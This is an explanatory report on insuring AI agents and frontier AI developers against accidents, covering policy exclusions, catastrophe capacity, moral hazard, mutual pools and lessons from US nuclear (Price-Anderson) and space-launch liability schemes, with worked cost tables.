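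Insurers pass on part of their risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If this insurer keeps the first $1 million of each loss and a reinsurer takes the rest, the reinsurer pays $4 million of the patient's damages. Without reinsurance, the insurer might sell only a much smaller policy.

Policies usually limit what the insurer pays for each incident as well as for each year, so the payout can depend on how the insurer counts incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents published in July, gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. If one faulty update made AI agents cancel 1,000 patients' appointments, insurers and their customers could similarly dispute whether that was one incident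 or 1,000. The blueprint's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit from a larger market for AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers or AI developers.

### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

Insurers prefer risks that many customers face independently and whose cost can be estimated from past losses. When a risk is new, they usually sell small policies, then adjust their prices as claims come in. Trout and colleagues think this approach will fail for AI agents. The length of task that agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims are of little use for estimating losses from this year's systems.

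The losses are also correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million and very rarely more than $20 million. But suppose all 1,000 companies run agents on the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in the model hits all of them. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It has to hold capital for the bad year and charge customers for doing so. Real insurers face some of this problem because three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on.

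The largest accidents would also exceed what insurers can pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, from December 2025, Trout estimates that the biggest single policies for property damage and liability cover a few billion dollars. A company that combines several can get at most about $20 billion. But insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a frontier AI developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail above $500 million.

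Those prices are very high compared with cyber insurance, which typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of the limit. A developer with a 1-in-200 chance of causing the $10 billion accident would pay 12 to 20 times the insurer's expected payout at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Some of the difference covers the cost of holding capital, and much of the rest reflects the insurer's doubt about whether the chance really is 1 in 200.

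### What policies covered in late 2026

Most insurance against AI accidents comes from policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. As of March 2026 it made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. Four kinds of policy matter most:

- Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property. It might pay if an agent built into a physical product hurt somebody.
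- Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in a company's products or services, such as an agent that gives wrong information or writes faulty code.
- Cyber insurance covers break-ins and data leaks. A few policies might pay a developer's damages if its agent opened a security hole in someone else's system.
- Directors' and officers' insurance covers managers accused of mismanaging a company or misleading its investors.

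The clinic patient's claim could fall between the first two, because the injury is physical but the booking agent is not part of a physical product. If the policy wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to side with the customer. Brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for the AI accidents that had happened by late 2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Catastrophes are less likely to be covered, because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

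Insurers have started to remove "silent" cover, which exists when a policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a general liability policy. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model would probably meet this definition, even if the injury came from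 something it did rather than something it wrote.

W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such filings, according to Trout and colleagues. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it. A think-tank report in September found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and most customers had not checked theirs (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

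People in the insurance industry disagree about how broadly policies should exclude AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it.

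A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Some add this cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit. Others sell separate policies for invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. Trout and colleagues call these policies expensive and often narrow, and estimate that the largest business users will need limits ten to a hundred times the current $50 million.

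They also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a flaw in the underlying model, since one flaw could produce thousands of claims. The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would leave businesses uninsured against the failures they are least able to prevent. It would also be hard to apply, because an investigator might have to rerun the same instructions on the bare model and check the data the customer used to retrain it to find out whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault.

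### What the large developers hold

In October 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own and that would cover only OpenAI. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's broker, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models.

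Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in October 2026, in its prospectus for a stock market listing. It warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had pirated to train its models. The company has also agreed to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

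But the largest developers can now pay large damages themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the whole $10 billion accident in the earlier example, where the developer had only $5 billion. Much of that money may soon be gone, since Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

### How insurance changes spending on safety

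Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion spent only $30 million on safety, because it could not pay for half of the harm. The table shows its expected total of safety spending, damages and premium, in millions of dollars, if a law makes it insure the other half. The cheapest choice is in bold. Each premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

| Safety spending | No insurance | Upper $5 billion insured, premium depends on safety | Upper $5 billion insured, fixed premium of 50 | Full $10 billion insured, fixed premium of 200 |
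|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 150 | **200** |
| 30 | **80** | 130 | **130** | 230 |
| 70 | 95 | **120** | 145 | 270 |
| 120 | 140 | 160 | 190 | 320 |

If the insurer can measure safety and set the premium accordingly, the developer spends the right amount on safety, $70 million. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the developer still spends $30 million. If that flat-rate policy also covers the developer's own half of the loss, the developer spends nothing, which is an example of moral hazard. The developer would not choose to buy even the well-priced policy, because its costs would be $120 million with the policy and $80 million without insurance.

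Pricing is one of six ways in which an insurer can make its customers safer.

| What the insurer does | Example from another industry | What it would need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Charges safer customers less | Drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30 per cent safer | Tests that predict losses |
| Inspects customers | Engineers visit power stations | Access to models and logs, several times a year |
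| Sets conditions for cover | Insurers expect electrical equipment to carry a safety mark | A clear standard, and no competitor that ignores it |
| Gives advice | Cyber insurers provide security consultants | Technical staff, and policies large enough to pay for them |
| Funds research | Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study electrical fires | A large share of the market, so that competitors don't get most of the benefit |
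| Lobbies for rules | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags | A rule that cuts the insurer's own losses |

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Trout and colleagues suggest running each agent through realistic tasks, counting its failures and using the results in place of missing claims data. But insurers can't tell whether the results predict claims until they have paid some. Many insurers also seem to know little about how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

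### When insurers regulate well

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares industries in which insurance reduced harm with others in which it made customers careless. The contrast is clearest for pollution. Insurance against small, frequent spills reduced pollution slightly at best and sometimes increased it, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies safer. One reason is that a large policy justifies the cost of inspections. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones.

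Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to make customers safer, because if one insurer spends heavily on a customer's safety, another can offer that customer a lower price the next year. Specialists do better than general insurers, and mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. Insurers have much more trouble with deliberate misuse, because criminals change their methods and move on to easier targets.

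Trout concludes that insurance could do the most good where a few large AI developers might cause a catastrophe that harms strangers. It would add little for small product faults, because companies already lose customers over them. For the richest developers, the main benefit would be a more sober judgment of the risk from an insurer that stands to lose $2 billion, rather than extra money for victims. Trout thinks founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that the company willing to build powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

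That argument assumes insurers can judge a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout's case studies give this mixed support. Insurers priced nuclear accidents reasonably well because they knew which risks to look for, but the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. Break-ins by AI agents are now a known danger, but a model that behaves well in every test and then does something nobody imagined would be much more like the attacks and the closures, and an insurer's price for it would be little better than a guess.

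### Fault, strict liability and buried findings

Strict liability makes payouts easier to predict. Under negligence, an insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is and also whether a court, years later, will find that the developer took too little care. Under strict liability it can mostly ignore the second question.

But strict liability makes insurance more expensive. In the earlier example, a careful developer that could pay in full had expected damages of $50 million under strict liability, but only $5 million under negligence with occasional court errors. A fair premium for full cover would therefore be ten times higher under strict liability. The worst case is $10 billion under both rules, so the insurer needs about the same amount of capital either way. Insurers would also need time to learn how courts interpret a new strict liability statute.

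Trout prefers strict liability mainly because of how insurers respond to each rule. An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame. Courts often judge a developer's care by what the rest of the industry does, so under negligence an insurer that covers the whole industry gains little from research that would raise that standard. Such an insurer would make careless developers catch up with the others but might not push the best ones to improve. This is a good argument for strict liability in an industry whose usual practice is too lax.

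Fear of liability can also stop companies from learning from accidents. Trout and colleagues warn that companies and their insurers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers, and suppress the findings of investigations so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. They see signs of this in cyber insurance. After a breach, the customer calls a hotline, the insurer sends in lawyers, and the lawyers bring in the technical investigators. Despite this warning, the blueprint recommends much the same arrangement for AI accidents.

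The paper proposes three remedies: compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, an anonymous database for less severe ones, and changes to the court rules on what evidence companies must hand over. Strict liability would help somewhat, because a company that must pay anyway has less reason to hide its mistakes. It would still have some reason to hide them, since the findings could help a victim prove causation.

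### Making insurance compulsory

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of a Japanese insurer, calls for compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, like the insurance that drivers must carry. It recommends combining this with strict liability for some harms and with the punitive damages Weil has proposed for uninsurable risks. Insurers might then cover near misses too, which would give them claims to learn from before a catastrophe. However, some American states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages.

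The effect of an insurance mandate depends on its details. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a bad version that would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover each for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for this business, make little effort to study the risk, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Trout's preferred version would apply only to the few frontier developers, who would each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes only. Insurers would need strong credit ratings and could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

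It also bars captives. A captive with enough money could pay victims as well as an outside insurer could, but its parent would control it, so it would provide no independent check. Whether to allow captives therefore depends on whether the legislature wants insurance mainly for compensation or mainly for safety.

The broad version would be better for the clinic patient, whose injury is far below any catastrophe threshold. Small application builders and deployers are the least able to pay for such an injury, and Trout agrees that insurance reliably helps when small companies cannot pay. A legislature could require modest cover from these small companies and much larger catastrophe cover from frontier developers.

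A large insurance requirement could force smaller developers out of the market. At premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had revenue of about $100 million a year in mid-2025. Exempting small companies solves that problem but leaves victims unprotected if an exempt company builds something dangerous. The better rule is to base the required cover on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless model pays little. Some companies would still close or merge, as some Texas oil drillers did.

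A more basic problem is that insurers might not sell the required policy, which would turn the mandate into a ban. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. Such an association makes ordinary insurers share the risk, and its premiums would be higher.

### Developers insuring each other

In a mutual, the developers would pool their money and pay for each other's accidents. Suppose five of them commit $2 billion each. If one causes a $10 billion accident, the victims can collect the full sum and the other four lose $8 billion between them. Each member therefore has a strong reason to check how careful the others are, and their engineers can do this better than an ordinary insurer's staff. The members would also share the benefit of safety research that none of them would fund alone.

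Supporters of a mutual tend to play down its weaknesses. The members are fierce rivals and would have to show their most valuable secrets to each other's engineers, or to people who report to them. They might instead agree on low standards, especially under negligence, where such standards would protect all of them in court. Five members are also very few for spreading risk, and several could have accidents at the same time if they used the same flawed safety method. An independent inspector that could publish its findings would reduce the first two problems, but only more money from outside would help with the third.

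Some of that money could come from catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money at high interest, but lose some or all of the principal if a specified disaster happens. The money sits in a trust from the start, so compensation doesn't depend on whether the investors can pay later. That makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also need someone to estimate the risk before they bought. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with difficulty, and think only governments could cover most of any larger loss.

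## Government guarantees in nuclear power and space launch

The United States has two long-running systems for accidents too large for private insurance, one for nuclear power and one for space launch. In both, insurers pay first, and Congress would have to approve any public money for victims of the largest accidents.

### How Price-Anderson pays for a reactor accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owner pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most legal defences, which brings the rule close to absolute liability.

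Suppose an accident at a large reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. The money would come from two layers:

1. The site's private insurance pays the first $500 million. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million a year for this policy, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the US nuclear regulator. That is about 0.2 per cent of the limit, compared with the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers quoted for AI catastrophe cover.
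2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this pool until an accident happens. The most they can owe for one accident is $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5 per cent surcharge.

Together the two layers can pay up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability for one accident. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress has undertaken to "thoroughly review" any accident that causes greater damage and take the necessary action. The Act doesn't say where the money would come from. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) describes the government's backing above the pool as unlimited, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress would have to approve any payment. Victims' compensation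 above the cap is therefore less certain than owners' protection from liability.

The pool also raises money slowly, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. It would take a little over four years to raise the $9.5 billion and nearly seven to raise the maximum.

The government carries more of the risk for small reactors and for its own contractors. Six 77-megawatt reactors at one plant would need a single policy of at most $74 million, and the government would pay the next $486 million in damages. The Department of Energy covers the entire liability of the companies that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Because those companies don't pay the damages themselves, the law allows fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for staff and directors who knowingly break the rules.

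### Nuclear liability in other countries

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 both make nuclear operators strictly and exclusively liable, require them to carry insurance, and let countries cap what they owe. Victims sue the operator, normally in the country where the accident happened, whereas under the Space Liability Convention they need a government to claim for them.

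The United States belongs to a newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015. Each member must have a national compensation system, and all members contribute to an extra layer of compensation above it. According to the NRC, that layer would provide up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States, far less than the $16.3 billion.

Channelling is meant to reassure suppliers and lenders, but it doesn't always do so. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help fund new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. By July its state-backed lenders were worried that they might have to pay for a meltdown, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026). The US commerce department had given them only verbal assurance that they would not. A law that channelled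 liability to AI developers would probably have to explicitly exempt investors and cloud companies to gain their trust.

### How launch law divides the risk

Congress set up the system for launches in 1988, partly because the United States owes compensation under the space treaties when a private American rocket does damage abroad. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss for each licensed launch. This is the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the activity, according to the definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

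Suppose the FAA sets this figure at $200 million, and the rocket then falls on a town and does $2 billion of damage. The company's insurer pays the first $200 million. The government may pay the other $1.8 billion, because it can cover up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars beyond the required insurance. The GAO, Congress's auditor, put this limit at $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation has probably raised it to about $4 billion since. If the damage exceeded the insurance and the government's limit combined, the company would be liable for the rest.

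The rules for this system, in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, contain several conditions:

- The FAA cannot require more than $500 million of insurance for claims by outsiders, plus $100 million for government property. It must accept less if the world market offers less at a reasonable price.
- The government pays nothing towards damage that results from the company's wilful misconduct.
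- The parties to a launch waive claims against each other. If the rocket explodes and destroys a customer's satellite, the customer bears that loss and cannot sue the launch company.
- The company's insurance must also protect its customers, its contractors and the government. An injured stranger could sue a parts supplier, but the launch company's insurer would pay.

The US government covers its share of space launch claims only if Congress votes to fund it. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018), from the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, puts “indemnification” in quotation marks because the statute only gives Congress a procedure for deciding whether to provide the money. Once a court determines that claims may exceed the required insurance, the president has 90 days to propose a compensation plan. Tolliver and colleagues report that insurers have long assumed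 the government would pay anyway.

Cackley, a GAO official, told Congress that the guarantee covers launch and re-entry but not most operations in orbit, and that it does not compensate passengers or crew. It also expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2024, SpaceNews reported an extension to September 2028. By contrast, the nuclear regulator can bring new reactors under Price-Anderson until the end of 2065.

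Other governments offer more. China, France and Russia had no limit on their guarantees in 2012, according to the GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2014). If France has to compensate another country, its 2008 space law lets it reclaim the money from the operator, but normally only up to about €60 million. If an accident did €1 billion of damage abroad, the operator would repay about 6 per cent and French taxpayers would bear the rest.

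American officials have warned that unlimited foreign guarantees put American launch companies at a disadvantage. AI developers could say the same about any country that promised to cover their competitors' liability, and governments might then compete to offer more generous guarantees.

### What the guarantees have paid

The launch guarantees are untested. By early 2014, no third-party claim against a private launch company had exceeded the company's insurance in any of the four countries, and no such claim is publicly known since. American companies carried out 730 licensed launches between 1989 and September 2024.

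The nuclear system has paid more, but only from the first layer. Tolliver and colleagues count 243 claims since 1957 and $522 million in insured losses. The largest sum followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and began helping people almost at once. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked for any unspent money back. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families.

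Channelling and insurance made the first payments quick, but disputes over the accident's effects lasted 24 years, until litigation ended in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in all, of which $42 million was compensation and most of the rest was legal costs.

Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without proof of fault and without a cap, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per site, about $1.5 billion at the time. TEPCO could not pay the difference. The government set up a public body to supply the money, took control of the company in 2012, and arranged for TEPCO and the other nuclear operators to repay the support over decades.

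The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident like Fukushima at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, assuming each reactor has its own second layer of coverage. That is a little over half of the Fukushima damages, and Congress would decide how to handle the rest.

Fukushima suggests that unlimited liability does not guarantee full payment, since the victims depended on the state. But because there was no cap, TEPCO and its competitors still owe much of the money, which would otherwise have fallen on taxpayers or the victims. Kierans and colleagues also point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

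### The subsidy and its effect on safety

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy, because the industry doesn't have to insure against its worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to the taxpayer. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor in 2008, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated it at about $22 million in 1990.

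Much of the disagreement is about the probability of a very rare event. Suppose an accident would do $90 billion of damage and the industry would pay $16.3 billion of it. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of such an accident in a year, the expected uncovered harm is about $740,000 a year per reactor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is about $7.4 million. No AI developer could estimate its own chance of a catastrophe even to within a factor of ten.

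The larger worry is moral hazard. In the $10 billion reactor accident, the owner's insurer would pay the first $500 million. An owner with a single reactor would then pay only its $100 million share of the pool, the same as owners whose reactors had run perfectly. Since the owner would bear only 1 per cent of the harm to the public, it would have little financial reason to buy expensive safety equipment.

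Defenders of the system reply that the pool makes operators watch each other, since the other owners would have to pay $9.4 billion after a serious accident at one plant. After Three Mile Island, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout cites research that found the institute very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

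This is good evidence that competitors can police each other, but weaker evidence that shared liability is enough to make them do it. Operators already shared some of each other's liability before 1979, though for much smaller sums, and they founded the institute only after an accident that year frightened the public. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's shared reputation and the constant threat of tougher regulation.

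Nuclear operators also have reasons other than liability to be careful, since an accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars and the regulator can withdraw their licence. Launch companies likewise lose their rockets in accidents and need the FAA's approval to fly. The safety records of the two industries therefore do not show that government guarantees do no harm to safety.

Refusing to offer a guarantee doesn't remove moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a bailout "charity hazard". A developer that expects the government to rescue it after a catastrophe already has a free, implicit guarantee. An explicit guarantee at least lets the government charge for it and attach conditions.

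### What a guarantee would do to an AI developer's spending

The earlier example shows how much the terms matter. The developer's agent could do $10 billion of damage, and society does best if the developer spends $70 million on safety. Suppose now that the developer is strictly liable and that one of the following arrangements pays the victims in full:

- Free guarantee: the developer pays the first $500 million and the government pays the rest.
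- Risk-based fee: the government gives the same guarantee but charges a fee equal to what it expects to pay, given the developer's safety spending.
- Right of recovery: the government pays the victims and then reclaims as much as the developer can afford.
- Pool: the developer pays the first $500 million, and five developers split the remaining $9.5 billion equally.

The table gives the developer's expected total cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold. The pool figures leave out payments towards other members' accidents, which the developer's own spending does not affect.

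| Safety spending | Free guarantee | Risk-based fee | Recovery, developer has $10 billion | Recovery, developer has $5 billion | Pool without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **10** | 200 | 200 | 100 | **48** |
| 30 | 35 | 130 | 130 | **80** | 54 |
| 70 | 72.5 | **120** | **120** | 95 | 82 |
| 120 | 122 | 160 | 160 | 140 | 129.6 |

With a free guarantee, the developer spends nothing on safety, and taxpayers can expect to pay $190 million. Without a guarantee, even the developer with only $5 billion spends $30 million on safety, so the guarantee makes an accident twice as likely.

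A risk-based fee brings the developer's spending back to $70 million, whereas a flat fee would leave it at zero. Like a risk-based insurance premium, the risk-based fee works only if it is compulsory and somebody can judge how safe each developer is.

A right of recovery works just as well if the developer can repay everything. If it has only $5 billion, the victims still receive their $10 billion, but the developer spends $30 million, as it did without a guarantee. A low ceiling on recovery, like the French one, would bring its spending back to zero.

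The pool alone doesn't give the developer enough reason to spend on safety, because the developer bears too little of the harm it causes. But if the developer spent $70 million on safety instead of nothing, the other four members would together save $114 million in expected payments, while the developer would be only $34 million worse off. The other members therefore have a strong reason to insist on the spending, provided they can inspect the developer's work and penalise it for refusing.

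Nuclear and launch law mainly use another solution, requiring the precautions as a condition of the licence. A government that knew what $70 million of good safety work should include could require that work and then provide the guarantee for free. Such a requirement would be much harder to write for AI.

### Trout's nuclear model for AI

Trout proposes a version of the nuclear system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. Developers of frontier models would bear liability for these events.

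The developer's liability would be strict, with most defences removed, although the developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. It would also be exclusive, so nobody could sue the deployer or the cloud company. Exclusivity reduces litigation and makes insurance cheaper. If a developer, its cloud host and a deployer each had to insure against the same $10 billion accident, insurers might have to set aside money for it three times. Liability would be limited because Trout expects premiums for unlimited cover to be prohibitive and thinks society has an interest in keeping premiums affordable.

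Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay from their own assets and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would have to pool their resources to offer that much cover, as they do for nuclear reactors. With no competitors to undercut them, they could afford to inspect developers and fund safety research. The government would cover losses that nobody could insure.

In 2024 this was a reasonable way to deal with developers that could not pay for a catastrophe, but it fits the richest developers less well now. Insurers could not come close to covering a cap well above the assets of a company with $131 billion on hand, and a cap they could cover would let the company keep most of its money after a catastrophe. Price-Anderson sets its cap at an amount insurers can cover. A better compromise for AI would be to require developers to buy as much insurance as the market can supply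 and to make them liable with their own assets for harm beyond that amount.

The comparison with nuclear power also has limits:

| | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where an accident can start | Known sites with 95 reactors in the scheme | Any computer that runs a copy of the model |
| Permission | A licence before the reactor operates | No general licence in the United States |
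| Hazard | Mainly radiation, which instruments can detect | Many kinds of harm, some of them perhaps still unknown |
| The company's own loss | Often the reactor | The model may still work afterwards |
| Who could share the cost | The owners of 95 reactors | A handful of developers |

The lack of a licence matters most when the government guarantees liabilities, because the government then has no way to require precautions in return. The guarantee for nuclear power weakens operators' incentives to take precautions, but American regulators make up for this with their power to shut down a reactor that fails an inspection. If Congress guaranteed AI developers' liabilities without giving any agency a similar power, it would weaken developers' incentives without that safeguard.

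A pool would be expensive for each AI developer because there are so few of them. To match the $16.3 billion available after a reactor accident, five developers with $500 million of insurance each would have to promise about $3.2 billion apiece, which only the largest could easily afford.

Exclusive liability is also harder to justify when someone other than the developer controls the system. A nuclear operator is liable for harm caused by theft and sabotage, and Kierans and colleagues would likewise hold AI developers responsible for misuse of their models. But a nuclear operator guards its own fuel, whereas a developer that has published its model's weights no longer controls the model. If a deployer removed the safeguards and connected the model to a power grid, exclusive liability would free the deployer from paying for a resulting blackout. A legislature could still channel victims'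 claims to the developer and let the developer recover the money from a reckless deployer.

Nuclear power also needed help that AI developers have not needed. The Congressional Research Service calls the liability limits crucial to establishing the industry in the 1950s, and nuclear companies still regard them as a condition for building new reactors. Frontier AI developers have raised enormous sums without such protection. A government guarantee for them would have to be justified by its benefits to victims and safety, and one provided free of charge would not improve safety.
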